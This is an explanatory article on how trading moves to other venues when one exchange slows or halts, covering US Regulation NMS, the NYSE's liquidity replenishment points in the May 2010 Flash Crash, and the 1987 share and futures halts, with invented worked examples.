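# Trading that moves to other venues when one exchange slows or halts

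## How shares trade on many venues, and what a stop on one leaves open

Shares in a large company trade in many places, and the exchange that lists the company is not always the busiest. When that exchange slows down, breaks down or halts trading under its own rules, the other places may stay open, and traders can try there instead. After the crash of October 1987, exchanges began adopting circuit breakers, which are rules that automatically slow or halt trading when prices move too far or too fast. Economists have disagreed about them ever since. One of the older objections is that a stop in one market makes price swings worse in others. *Circuit Breakers*, by Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, traces this objection to a 1994 paper by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam. A similar worry applies to any stop that binds one party and leaves its rivals free, including a pause by a single AI company or country.

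### Orders, prices and venues

An order is an instruction to buy or sell some number of shares. A market order takes the best price available. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and if nobody will trade at that price, it rests on the order book until somebody does or the sender cancels it. The bid is the highest price at which someone is ready to buy, and the offer is the lowest price at which someone is ready to sell. The spread is the gap between them. Depth is the number of shares people are waiting to buy or sell at or near those prices. A share is liquid when people can buy or sell a lot of it near the current price, which requires a narrow spread and decent depth.

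Much of that depth comes from market makers, firms that post a bid and an offer at the same time and earn the spread between them. Shares that a market maker has just bought may fall in price before it finds a buyer, so it usually hedges, often with an index future, a contract on the value of a whole share index at a later date. The best-known American example is the E-mini S&P 500, which trades on the Chicago exchange CME. It is also a rough substitute for the shares themselves, because an investor who cannot sell a basket of large American companies can sell the future.

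A venue is any place where buyers' and sellers' orders meet. It can be an exchange, an off-exchange trading system, or a dealer that fills customers' orders from its own holdings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, reports in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) that 17 exchanges trade US-listed shares, roughly twice as many as in 2005, and that more than half of all volume has regularly traded off-exchange since the end of 2024. An order router chooses among these venues for every order. SEC staff guidance includes in this category any broker that directs orders for its customers or for itself. In practice, the router is software that chooses far faster than a person could.

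Trading in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) spread quickly to other venues. The exchange handled 79.1% of this trading in January 2005 and 25.1% in October 2009, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). Until October 2006, people on the exchange floor did most of the NYSE's trading by hand.

A listing exchange can lose most of the trading volume in a share and still lead other venues on price. Here, the primary market is the venue whose prices the others follow, usually the listing exchange. The smaller venues that trade the same share are satellite markets. If the satellites rely on the primary market's prices, a stop there removes their price reference as well as a place to trade.

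### How US rules tie the venues together

In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules meant to make many competing venues behave, from an investor's point of view, something like one market. Its core is Rule 611, which bans "trading through": a venue may not execute an order at a price worse than a protected quote on display somewhere else. (Strictly, the rule obliges each venue to maintain procedures reasonably designed to prevent this.)

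Suppose exchange X offers 200 shares at $20.00, exchange Y offers 500 at $20.02, and a customer's order to buy 100 shares arrives at Y. While X's quote is protected, Y may not fill the order at $20.02. It can fill the order at $20.00 if someone there will match X's price, cancel it back to the broker, or send it on to X. The SEC is explicit that Rule 611 never requires anyone to route an order to the best quote. But a broker that cannot reach every exchange is at a disadvantage, so most firms have built or rented connections to all of them. Firms use these connections to get the best price on an ordinary day, and the same connections let orders go elsewhere when a venue stops.

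Protection covers only an exchange's best bid and best offer, not the orders at worse prices behind them. The quote must appear in the shared data feeds that combine prices from all exchanges, and it must be automated, so that an incoming order can execute against it at once, up to its full displayed size. The SEC loosened the "at once" requirement in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016), which allows a deliberate delay if it is too short to impair access to the quote.

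A slow quote therefore gets no protection. An exchange that has reason to believe it cannot execute automatically must immediately mark its quotes as manual, and other venues may then trade at worse prices. In the invented case, once X slows down and marks its $20.00 offer as manual, Y is free to sell at $20.02. The reform deliberately changed the older rule, which had protected manual and automated quotes alike, so a fast venue had to respect a price on the NYSE floor that might take many seconds to reach. The SEC noted that nearly everyone who commented on the reform thought this was badly out of date.

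A venue can also fail without announcing it. Its quotes stay on the screen and still look automated, but orders sent to it get no response. The first of Rule 611's nine exceptions covers a venue suffering a "failure, material delay, or malfunction" of its systems, according to *Order protection rule* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Traders call this exception self-help. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, explains that an exchange may declare self-help against another that repeatedly fails to respond to incoming orders within one second. The first exchange can then ignore the other's prices.

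Two more exceptions matter to traders in a hurry. A large buyer may take the 500 shares at Y immediately if it simultaneously sends an order for the 200 cheaper ones at X. The rule's term for these orders is intermarket sweep orders. A venue may also execute at a price that would have been acceptable at any point in the previous second, because quotes can change faster than anyone can check them.

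If a venue halts and withdraws its quotes, no exception is needed, because there are no quotes left to trade through. The American rules therefore hold orders to a venue's prices only while it works properly. If it slows, stops responding or shuts, orders can still go to the other venues over existing physical connections.

In June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 611, arguing that it had added cost and complexity, had helped small exchanges to multiply, and was no longer necessary now that routing technology connects everyone. Changes to Regulation NMS could come in early 2027, according to *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026). Rescission would probably not leave orders stuck on a stopped venue, since brokers would keep their connections to other venues and their separate duty to seek the best terms for customers. But it might leave fewer venues to trade on, if critics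 are right that the rule's guaranteed protection keeps some little-used exchanges in business.

### Whom a stop binds

How much trading can move elsewhere depends first on how many venues the stop covers. The narrowest kind is a slowdown on one venue, which still accepts orders but handles some of them late or by hand while its competitors trade at full speed. The NYSE's liquidity replenishment points worked this way in 2010. They were price limits at which the exchange switched a share from automatic to slower, partly manual trading.

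During a halt or an outage, a venue executes no ordinary trades. The cause may be a circuit breaker, a decision by the exchange's managers or a computer failure. Many European exchanges use a type of halt that Clapham and colleagues call a volatility interruption, in which an auction replaces continuous trading. Orders collect for a while and then trade together at one price. Customers can still send orders during the auction, but they cannot trade on that exchange until it ends. They may be able to trade right away on other venues.

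Most circuit breakers seem to apply to only one venue. Clapham and colleagues surveyed exchanges around the world in the spring of 2016. Of the 44 that replied, 38 had circuit breakers, but only 32% of those coordinated them with other venues. Of the 29 that answered a question about coordination, 20 favoured it in principle. The survey is a decade old and covers only exchanges that responded, so the percentages are a rough guide.

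A regulatory halt of one share binds every venue in the country that trades it, typically while the company publishes important news. Traders can't legally trade the share in that country during the halt, but they can still trade a competitor's shares, or a future on an index in which the company has a small weight. A market-wide halt stops all shares on all of a country's venues together, but trading can continue on foreign markets and in any instruments the rule omits. Both are coordinated halts, meaning that they bind every venue trading the instrument at the same time. Clapham and colleagues use "market-wide" differently, for a halt of every instrument on a single market, which may leave rival venues unaffected.

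### What happens to a blocked order

An order that runs into a stop can wait, move or disappear. It waits if it stays on the stopped venue's book, or in the trader's own system, until trading resumes. It moves if the trader or the router sends it to another venue or turns it into a trade in a substitute such as an index future. It disappears if the trader gives up, perhaps because the price they wanted is no longer available or because the stop alarmed them.

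Traders can easily send new orders to other venues, but moving orders already resting on the stopped venue is harder. A trader has to cancel them there before sending them elsewhere or risk buying the same shares twice, and a venue whose computers have failed may not confirm the cancellation. Impatient sellers could therefore leave within milliseconds while the resting buy orders that might have matched theirs stay stuck on the stopped venue. Volume on the other venues would then rise while liquidity there got worse.

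In their preliminary report on the crash of May 2010, the CFTC and SEC staffs described two opposing hypotheses about the NYSE's slowdowns. One was that the slowdowns had pushed orders to other venues for immediate execution, with a net loss of liquidity. The other was that the pauses had given buyers time to gather and absorb the selling.

The venues that stay open may also be disrupted. When a market maker on a satellite market can't see the primary market's price, it may widen its spread or stop quoting until that price returns. The open venues then lose some of the trading they would have had even if the primary market had stayed open.

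### Measuring what moves

The migration rate puts a number on this:

m = A / N

A is the volume that other venues trade during the stop beyond what they would have traded without it. N is the volume the stopped venue would have traded in the same period. An m of 1 means the other venues gained as much volume as the stopped venue lost, and an m of 0 means they gained none. If a venue has only slowed, N should be the volume lost to the slowdown.

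Suppose 100 shares of a company normally trade in ten minutes, 30 on one venue and 70 across all the others. The first venue then stops trading for ten minutes.

| Invented case | Stopped venue | Other venues | Others' market share | A | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ten minutes | 30 | 70 | 70% | – | – |
| Stop, nothing moves | 0 | 70 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Stop, most trading moves | 0 | 91 | 100% | 21 | 0.7 |
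| Stop, the others shrink too | 0 | 49 | 100% | −21 | −0.7 |

The market-share column doesn't show whether trading moved to the other venues. Their share rises from 70% to 100% whether their volume grew, stayed the same or fell by nearly a third, because the stop removes the halted exchange's trades from the total. A headline saying that rival venues "captured" all the trading during an outage would be accurate for all three stops. Only the change in the other venues' volume, measured against a reasonable estimate of what they would have traded anyway, distinguishes the three.

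The migration rate is hard to estimate because nobody can observe N, the trading that would have happened on the halted venue, or how much the other venues would have traded without the halt. Volumes from an average day are a poor substitute, because circuit breakers go off on unusual days. Suppose alarming news has doubled trading everywhere, so that without the halt the first venue would have traded 60 shares and the others 140. If the first venue halts and none of its trading moves, the others still trade 140. A researcher using the ordinary volumes of 30 and 70 would calculate A as 140 − 70 = 70 and N as 30, and report a migration rate of 2.3 when the true rate is zero.

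Researchers can do better by using volume in the minutes just before the stop, or volume at the same moment in similar shares that did not stop, but both measures have flaws. The minutes before a halt often include the rush of trading that triggered it, which inflates the baseline and makes migration look too small. Some of the blocked trading may also have moved into the similar shares. Technical failures are easier to work with because faulty software usually has nothing to do with the day's news. Ordinary volume is then a reasonable stand-in for N, unless a flood of orders brought the system down.

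## The New York Stock Exchange slowdowns in the 2010 Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the NYSE slowed trading in nearly a third of its listed securities within half an hour. Other venues kept trading the same shares normally, so sellers who did not want to wait could go there. During those minutes, some NYSE-listed shares sold for a cent each on other venues, and the exchanges later argued about whether the slowdowns were to blame. Federal investigators concluded that the slowdowns had not caused the crash. Their evidence is good for the market as a whole but weaker for the individual shares that fell furthest.

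### Twenty minutes on May 6

Share prices had been falling all day on bad news about European government debt. CFTC and SEC staff described the decline before about 2:40 p.m. as significant but not extraordinary. Share indices and index futures then dropped by more than 5% in five minutes and regained more than 5% in the next ten. One trader sold E-mini futures as a hedge from about 2:32 to 2:51, accounting for roughly 9% of the contract's volume in that time. The futures began to recover after CME's systems paused trading in them for five seconds at 2:45:28. By the close, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down 3.2%.

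Most individual shares fell and rose with the indices. About 86% of US-listed securities had daily lows less than 10% away from their 2:40 price. The other 14% fell further, some to a cent. Exchanges later cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, generally trades at prices at least 60% away from the last price at 2:40. More than three-quarters of these "broken trades" took place between 2:45 and 2:55, when the futures were mostly already recovering.

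There were two falls, and the NYSE's slowdowns, called liquidity replenishment points (LRPs), are a poor explanation of the first. Index futures and shares listed on Nasdaq, the NYSE's main rival, had no LRPs, yet they fell about as far as most NYSE-listed shares. Cisco, listed on Nasdaq, lost 7.5% from its 2:40 p.m. price, and IBM, listed on the NYSE, lost 7.2%. In the second fall, a minority of shares dropped much further than the market, and LRPs may have contributed to some of these drops by leading sellers to trade on other venues.

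### How a liquidity replenishment point worked

The NYSE set price limits for each share, about 1% to 5% above and below its recent trading prices. Inside those limits, its computers matched orders automatically. When selling pushed the price down to the lower limit, automatic execution against the exchange's bids stopped and the share switched to a slower auction run by a person. The switch affected only one side of the order book, making the bid a slow quote when the share was falling and the offer a slow quote when it was rising.

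During a slowdown, the trader in charge worked for the designated market maker, the firm the exchange assigns to a share with a duty to keep its trading orderly. This trader could look for buyers, buy for the firm's own account, and then match the waiting orders at a price that cleared them. Automatic trading resumed after that, or sooner if no unmatched orders were left. The staffs did not count slowdowns that ended within a second.

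Other venues and order routers were allowed, but not required, to bypass the NYSE's slow quote. A router with a sell order therefore had to either wait on the NYSE for an unknown time or sell immediately elsewhere, perhaps at a worse price.

An invented order shows what hung on that choice. A share has been trading at $40.00, and its lower LRP is at $39.00. Sellers have already used up the better bids on the other venues. These buy orders remain:

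| Price | Shares wanted on the NYSE | Shares wanted on all other venues |
|---|---|---|
| $39.90 | 300 | – |
| $39.50 | 400 | – |
| $39.00 (LRP) | 300 | – |
| $38.95 | – | 100 |
| $38.90 | 1,000 | – |
| $38.50 | 2,000 | 200 |
| $37.50 | – | 200 |
| $34.00 | – | 300 |
| $0.01 | – | 10,000 |

The one-cent bid is a stub quote. Market makers posted such quotes to satisfy a requirement that they always show a price and never expected anyone to trade at them.

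A market order to sell 1,500 shares arrives at the NYSE. The first 1,000 shares sell at $39.90, $39.50 and $39.00. The price has reached the liquidity replenishment point (LRP), so automatic execution stops with 500 shares unsold. If the rest of the order stays at the NYSE, the designated market maker can match it with the bids at $38.90, and the seller receives $19,450 for those 500 shares.

Suppose instead that the router cancels the 500 shares and sends them to the other venues. It sells 100 at $38.95, 200 at $38.50 and 200 at $37.50, for a total of $19,095. The last two sales are below the NYSE's bid of $38.90, which is legal because that bid is slow. The seller receives only $355 less than if all 500 shares had sold at the NYSE's bid. But the latest reported price is now $37.50, and the other venues have almost no buyers left. If a second seller sends those venues a market order for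 500 shares, 300 sell at $34.00 and the last 200 at one cent each, while buyers on the NYSE still want 3,000 shares at $38.50 or more.

If the NYSE in this example had no bids below $39.00, the orders that leave for other venues would do just as badly as before, but the slowdown would not be to blame, because a fast NYSE would have had no buyers for them either. Waiting helps sellers only if new buyers arrive. The effect of an LRP therefore depends on how many buyers remained below the limit when the slowdown began, and on how many arrived or left because of it.

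### The quarrel between the exchanges

In their preliminary report of May 18, 2010, the CFTC and SEC staffs took no position on whether LRPs had driven orders away or attracted buyers. The NYSE publicly defended its slowdowns, while Nasdaq's executives criticised them.

The NYSE could defend its slowdowns by noting that none of the 20,761 broken trades took place there. Nasdaq had 12,306 of them, or 59.3%, though it handled only 28.8% of all trades between 2:40 and 3:00. Another 4,903 were on NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange under the same ownership as the NYSE. The staffs thought the slowdowns were probably the reason the NYSE had none. On this view, the slowdowns worked for sellers who accepted a short wait, because they got sensible prices. The absurd prices came from routers that did not wait and computers that matched sales with one-cent placeholder bids, and any fault lay with the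 venues that did not slow down.

The NYSE's rivals could answer that a venue that stops executing automatically will naturally have few bad executions to cancel. The sellers had moved to other venues just as those venues were running short of buyers, and the NYSE's own buyers were out of immediate reach. No one routing an order could tell how long a slowdown would last, and in a market that had just fallen 5% in five minutes, it was reasonable to take a price that was available now. On this view, the NYSE avoided bad executions by shifting the selling to other venues. Fast venues had at least kept giving customers the immediate execution they asked for.

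The best bid on any venue for shares of Accenture, a consulting company listed on the NYSE, fell from about $30 at 2:47:47 to one cent at 2:47:54. Within the same second, some buyers paid more than $30 while some sellers got a cent. The one-cent trades easily met the standard for cancellation, but no NYSE trade had to be cancelled, so they must all have happened on other venues. The NYSE could argue that they resulted from orders bypassing it, and its rivals could argue that they resulted from the NYSE turning orders away.

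Procter & Gamble, also listed on the NYSE, is the more famous case. It fell from over $60 to a low of $39.37 at 2:47:15, in about three and a half minutes, and was above $60 again about a minute later. The low was 36% below its 2:40 price, the largest drop of any company in the Dow. Early news reports blamed the whole crash on a very large mistaken order in its shares. The staffs thought this unlikely because the stock's decline began at 2:44, about four minutes after the market's.

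The lowest price on any venue was $39.37, and it very probably came from somewhere other than the NYSE. Automatic trading on the NYSE would have reached that price only after passing through about nine limits in a row, each no more than 5% from the last, with a slowdown at each. This fits the hypothesis that orders left, but it doesn't show that the slowdown caused the low. A better measure would be the gap between $39.37 and the lowest price on the NYSE, because a wide gap would mean that the market for the share had split in two. Even a wide gap wouldn't show how many shares the NYSE's buyers would have taken at the higher price.

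The two sides agreed more about the remedy than about who was to blame. If slowing trading on one venue is useless or harmful while the others stay fast, the obvious solution is to halt them all together. Within weeks, the exchanges began adopting trading halts in individual stocks that applied on every venue.

### What the staffs concluded in September

The final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, concluded that liquidity replenishment points (LRPs) had not caused the broad crisis. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates the report September 30, 2010, and *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010) announced its release the next day.

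Between 2:30 and 3:00, more than 1,000 securities had an LRP slowdown that lasted longer than a second, compared with 20 to 30 in the same half-hour of a normal day. But the staffs found that more than 80% of the 326 securities with broken trades were not listed on the NYSE. The exchange traded only its own listings, so its slowdowns could not have directly affected those securities.

They then looked for cases like the invented one above, in which buyers on the NYSE were still waiting below the limit while sellers went to other venues. The liquidity left on the NYSE might have been enough to absorb the selling in only 19 slowdowns, across 12 stocks. In the rest, sellers lost access to very little liquidity.

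However, the final report found that LRPs had some effect on the market. Traders took the wave of slowdowns as a warning that something was wrong, and some of them withdrew.

### How far the evidence reaches

The 80% figure is weaker than it looks. It mostly reflects what happened to exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds whose own shares trade on an exchange like a company's. They made up 227 of the 326 securities, and nearly all of them had their listing on NYSE Arca. The preliminary report's counts allow a fairer comparison, between securities listed on the NYSE and securities listed on Nasdaq, where no LRP applied:

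| Primary listing | Securities traded | With broken trades | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE | 3,277 | 56 | 1.7% |
| Nasdaq | 2,946 | 42 | 1.4% |
| NYSE Arca | 1,088 | 225 | 20.7% |
| Amex | 567 | 3 | 0.5% |

If slowdowns had been a major cause of extreme prices, the NYSE's proportion should be well above Nasdaq's. It is only slightly higher, and the difference could easily be chance. This supports the CFTC and SEC staffs' conclusion better than their own figure does, but it isn't decisive, because the two exchanges listed different kinds of company. The staffs noted that sales at stub quotes were concentrated in smaller companies, which have fewer buyers. If Nasdaq's companies were smaller on average, we would expect more broken trades there, and near-equal proportions would then mean that the slowdowns did some harm to NYSE-listed stocks.

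More than 1,000 securities had LRP slowdowns, but at most 56 of them had broken trades, so LRPs rarely led to prices extreme enough for an exchange to cancel the trades.

The 60% threshold for cancelling trades was very high. The staffs understood that exchanges usually cancel trades 10% to 20% away from the market when an error affects only one or a few securities. On May 6, a sale of Procter & Gamble at $39.37, more than a third below its 2:40 price, stood. No company in the Dow had a trade cancelled that day, although four fell by more than 10%: Procter & Gamble, 3M, Hewlett-Packard and General Electric. All four had their main listing on the NYSE, but this is weak evidence against the LRPs because 27 of the index's 30 companies were NYSE-listed. Four companies chosen at random from the index would all be NYSE-listed 64% of the time.

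The finding of 19 slowdowns in 12 stocks is the most direct evidence on the question. Those 12 stocks are about 1% of the securities that had slowdowns, so the typical slowdown did not cut sellers off from many buyers. But the dispute was about the small group that fell furthest, and only 56 NYSE-listed securities had broken trades. If all 12 stocks were among those 56, LRPs could have contributed to about a fifth of the worst cases.

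The count may also be too low because one low-priced sale can trigger others. Many investors leave their brokers stop-loss orders, which become market orders to sell once the price falls to a set level. The preliminary report raised the possibility that these orders had set each other off in a chain. In the invented case, a sale at $37.50 on a thin venue would trigger every stop-loss order set between $37.50 and $38.90, causing new selling that waiting would have avoided. An investigator who compares the NYSE's remaining bids with all the selling that followed would find the bids inadequate, even though they could have absorbed the first order and prevented the others.

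The error can also run in the other direction, because some of the buyers still waiting on the NYSE during a slowdown might have cancelled if the exchange had stayed fast and sellers had begun to hit their bids. The staffs said only that the liquidity "might" have been enough, which allows for this possibility.

A count of waiting orders can't include buyers who had already left, or who would have come if the exchange had been operating as usual. The staffs learned that some buyers took the slowdowns as a warning, but nobody has measured how much they would otherwise have traded. The slowdowns could plausibly have driven buyers away, because a firm that makes markets with computers has to decide within moments whether a wild price is real or a fault in its data. When trading slows in hundreds of stocks at once, the firm has good reason to stop quoting until someone has checked. If it also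 quotes on Nasdaq or BATS, another electronic exchange, it may stop quoting there as well, which would leave fewer orders to trade against on those exchanges even if the slowdown sent no orders to them.

It is unclear how many firms left. The staffs obtained data on the ten largest suppliers of liquidity at each exchange between 2:00 and 3:00. When volume jumped at 2:40, these firms together supplied more shares and a larger percentage of the total. The staffs warned that the figures could hide big differences between firms and did not show the prices at which the firms were willing to trade. Anecdotal evidence also suggested that at least some large firms had pulled out.

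The NYSE slowdowns may also have affected ETFs indirectly. A firm that makes a market in an ETF calculates its price from the prices of the shares the fund holds, and hedges by trading those shares or close substitutes. If hundreds of these shares are slow on their primary market and trading at scattered prices elsewhere, the firm may not know what the fund is worth and may leave only a stub quote. The preliminary report listed difficulty in hedging among the possible reasons why ETFs suffered so badly, but did not link it to LRPs. If there was a link, the slowdowns would have indirectly affected some of the 80% that appear to clear the NYSE. This is speculative, and the fall in the wider market could have made hedging difficult even without the slowdowns.

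The timing of the LRPs doesn't show whether the slowdowns helped to start the sharp fall in prices. The number of securities with LRPs began rising between 1:00 and 1:30 and passed 200 between 2:00 and 2:30. In slides for a joint meeting with the CFTC, the SEC (2010) placed that rise ahead of the fall. But an LRP takes effect because a price has already moved too far, and prices move further when there are fewer buyers. The preliminary report suggested that the rise might be a sign of thinning liquidity on the NYSE, in which case the LRPs resulted from a shortage that already existed. Half-hourly counts can't show whether the slowdowns contributed to the fall or only reflected that shortage, because the period from 2:30 to 3:00 covers the ten minutes before the steepest fall, the fall itself and most of the recovery.

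### Did trading leave the NYSE?

Prices are only indirect evidence of movement between venues. The staffs also counted trades on each venue in the twenty minutes before 2:40 and the twenty minutes after it:

| Venue | Trades, 2:20–2:40 | Trades, 2:40–3:00 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE | 667,368 | 1,039,233 | +56% |
| Nasdaq | 1,482,761 | 2,052,647 | +38% |
| NYSE Arca | 886,899 | 1,110,765 | +25% |
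| BATS | 988,252 | 1,177,318 | +19% |
| Off-exchange | 1,287,489 | 1,101,252 | −14% |

While the NYSE was slowing trading in a record number of stocks, its share of all trades rose from 11.7% to 14.6%, a bigger gain than any of its large rivals made. This increase is hard to explain if the slowdowns drove most trading away from the exchange.

The clearest shift was from off-exchange venues to exchanges. Dealers and private trading systems executed fewer trades while almost all other venues executed more, and their portion of the total fell from 22.5% to 15.4%. Dealers who would normally have bought from their customers were not required to stop, but they probably did not want to own shares in a collapsing market and passed the orders on to exchanges.

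These totals can't be used to calculate a migration rate for the slowdowns. They combine NYSE-listed shares with thousands of securities that the NYSE never traded, and the seconds when a share was slow with the many minutes when it was not. An exchange could lose most of its trade in a share for thirty seconds and regain it all in the next five minutes. Calculating the rate would require at least the volume in each slowed share, on each venue, during each slowdown. The table does rule out a large and lasting move away from the NYSE.

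### Self-help against NYSE Arca

Traders could also bypass a venue when a competing exchange declared self-help against it. Nasdaq declared self-help against NYSE Arca at 2:37 p.m., and a smaller exchange owned by Nasdaq did the same a minute later. BATS and the National Stock Exchange followed, but only after the main share indices had reached their lows.

It looked suspicious that two exchanges had cut their links to Arca just before the market collapsed, because Arca listed almost all ETFs, and ETFs had by far the most broken trades. If Nasdaq's customers could no longer reach the buyers on Arca, their sell orders might have used up the other bids on Nasdaq and executed at the stub quotes there.

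However, when an exchange declares self-help against Arca, it stops only its own routing of orders there. Brokers with their own connections to Arca can still use them. The CFTC and SEC staffs knew of no broker that had declared self-help before the indices hit bottom. They thought that brokers who wanted Arca's prices would probably have sent orders there directly anyway, rather than through Nasdaq.

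If rivals' refusal to route orders to Arca had cut it off from the market, its share of trading should have dropped, but it did not. The final report by CFTC and SEC staff put Arca's share of volume at 14.7% before the declarations and 15.4% after them. In the preliminary count of trades, its share was almost flat, at 15.5% before and 15.6% after.

Arca's overall share calls for the same caution as the NYSE's totals, because Arca traded thousands of company stocks as well as ETFs. It could have lost ETF orders from Nasdaq and gained enough other business to keep its overall share steady. A loss confined to ETFs would have mattered a good deal, because about one in five of the securities listed on Arca had broken trades. Arca's minute-by-minute share of ETF trading from 2:37 would be a much better test than its share of all trading.

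## Futures that trade while shares are stopped, and the reverse

When shares stop trading, some sellers can turn to index futures, and when the futures stop, some can turn to shares or to a fund that holds them. Both kinds of halt have happened since 1987. In the episodes with usable figures, less trading moved to the other market than one might expect, and much of the trouble came from missing or out-of-date prices rather than a rush of orders.

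### How index arbitrage ties shares to futures

A future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, normally costs slightly more than the shares in the index. Somebody who buys the shares gives up interest on the money but collects dividends, while the buyer of a future keeps the interest and gets no dividends. The fair price of the future is therefore roughly

F = S × (1 + (r − d) × T)

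where S is the index, r the yearly interest rate on Treasury bills, d the yearly dividend yield and T the time in years until the future expires. Take an invented index at 1,000, an interest rate of 4%, a dividend yield of 2% and three months to run. The future should cost about 1,005.

Suppose that a large seller pushes the future down to 990 while the index stays at 1,000. A pension fund that owns the shares can sell them for 1,000 and buy the future at 990. Over the three months it earns 10 in interest and misses 5 in dividends. It then buys the shares back at an effective cost of 990, which leaves it 15 better off than if it had kept them. In this trade, called index arbitrage, the fund's buying lifts the future and its selling lowers the shares. The gap closes, but selling that began in Chicago has spread to New York. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated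 the 1987 crash for the White House, described index arbitrage as the channel that carried selling pressure between the markets, not its source.

Arbitrage between a future and its shares pays only if both halves of the trade go through at about the expected prices. Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010?* (2011), included an arbitrageur in a computer simulation of the crash. The arbitrageur trades when the gap between an index and its shares exceeds a margin for costs and delays. If it is trading an index against three shares and only three of the four trades succeed, it waits for a set time and then reverses the ones it has made. A halt in one share is enough to cause this reversal. An arbitrageur that has already bought the future will then sell it, adding to the selling in the market that is still open.

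### What breaks when one side stops

When shares stop trading, the index becomes inaccurate first. Its publisher calculates it from each share's last traded price, so a share that has not traded since yesterday is included at yesterday's price.

Suppose an index closed at 1,000 and overnight news cuts 10% from the value of every company in it. In the morning, shares making up 70% of the index open 10% lower, and the other 30% have not opened. The published index still uses the previous day's closing prices for the unopened shares, so it stands at 0.7 × 900 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 930. The future, which expires so soon that interest and dividends can be ignored, trades at 900. It looks 30 points too cheap compared with the index, but 900 is the correct value.

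An arbitrageur who believes the 930 buys the future at 900 and sends in orders to sell all the shares at whatever price they fetch. The result depends on where the missing 30% open:

| Invented case: the halted shares open | Proceeds from the open 70% | Proceeds from the halted 30% | Total | Gain or loss against the future at 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, as the index implies | 630 | 300 | 930 | +30 |
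| 10% down, like the rest | 630 | 270 | 900 | 0 |
| 20% down, under the weight of waiting orders | 630 | 240 | 870 | −30 |

If a fraction h of the index is halted and every share has really fallen by x, the published index understates the fall by h × x. Here that is 30% of 10%, or 3% of yesterday's close. The error is larger if the halted shares have the worst news, which is often why they are halted.

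A market maker that hedges its shares with futures has to carry the risk itself if the futures stop trading. It can respond by widening its spread, quoting for fewer shares or leaving the market. A futures dealer has the same problem when the shares stop, and also doesn't know whether the futures price is sensible.

### Late openings on October 19, 1987

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow fell almost 23%. The sellers included portfolio insurers, firms that followed formulas for selling as the market fell and mostly sold futures. At that time one dealer, called a specialist, ran the market in each NYSE share. Many specialists had so many sell orders at 9:30 a.m. that they did not start trading. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 187 NYSE shares, or 8% of the list, failed to open on time. By 11:30, 41 still had not opened.

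Futures opened sharply lower, but the published indices still used Friday's prices for shares that had not opened, so futures appeared to be at a record discount. Before the opening, arbitrageurs had put about $250 million of sell orders into DOT, the NYSE's automated order system, planning to buy futures later. When the specialists opened their shares, prices were far lower, roughly where the futures had already been. The arbitrageurs had sold for less than they expected, and from about 10:50 they hurried to buy futures. By 11:00 the futures were above the index, and shares then rose for an hour.

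A *Final Report* (1988) on the crash, apparently by a committee of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, called the opening discount "an illusion". The exchange had an interest in defending its futures, but two other investigations supported this conclusion. Lawrence Harris, an economist at the University of Southern California, and the CFTC each recalculated the index to allow for shares that were not trading.

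The illusion probably made the opening worse, though it can't explain most of the selling. About $2 billion of shares traded in the first half hour, eight times the arbitrageurs' early orders, and one group of mutual funds sold about $500 million. Still, some stocks that opened late opened too low. Shares in two large companies opened around 10:30 at 17% and 19% below Friday's close, then rose 13% and 16% within an hour while the Dow slipped 1.4%.

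Some selling did move from futures to shares that day. Futures became so cheap that portfolio insurers who were authorized to sell shares sold those instead. Sales of whole baskets of shares outside index arbitrage came to $2.3 billion, and the task force attributed most of that to insurers who had switched from futures. Index arbitrage accounted for another $1.7 billion. The futures market was open all day, so these sales moved because of price rather than a trading halt.

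After about 2:00 p.m., DOT became too slow for arbitrageurs to rely on. Some stopped selling shares through it, so they also stopped buying futures. The futures fell to 20 points below the index. The gap frightened share buyers, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter. This happened without any rule stopping either market, because the connection between them had failed.

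### Fifty minutes without futures

The next morning, the NYSE barred brokers from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own account. In the task force's sample of large institutions, arbitrage sales of shares dropped from $1,774 million on Monday to $128 million on Tuesday. Arbitrageurs' purchases of the main index future dropped from $1,582 million to $119 million. The ban reduced selling in the share market but removed some of the futures market's most dependable buyers.

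Between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., the futures fell 27%. Their low point implied a Dow of about 1,400 when the published Dow was just above 1,700. Part of that gap may again have come from old prices, since trading in 175 NYSE shares stopped at some point that day. But the task force thought the absence of arbitrageurs had contributed greatly to the fall. It compared the discount to a billboard warning share investors of worse to come. The discount also made shares look expensive to anybody who could buy the futures instead.

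At 12:15, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended its futures. Many individual shares had stopped trading in New York, the whole NYSE was widely rumored to be about to close, and the Chicago exchange did not want to be the only one trading. The NYSE stayed open, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes, which suggests that the blocked futures sellers did not all move to shares. Futures resumed just after 1:00, still 17 points below the index. The insurers started selling them again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour.

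The task force's explanation is that the suspension cut most portfolio insurers off from the market. Several of the large ones were allowed to trade only futures, not their clients' shares, so their orders had to wait. The suspension also removed the visible futures discount, which investors had taken as a sign of further declines, and left bargain hunters with only shares to buy.

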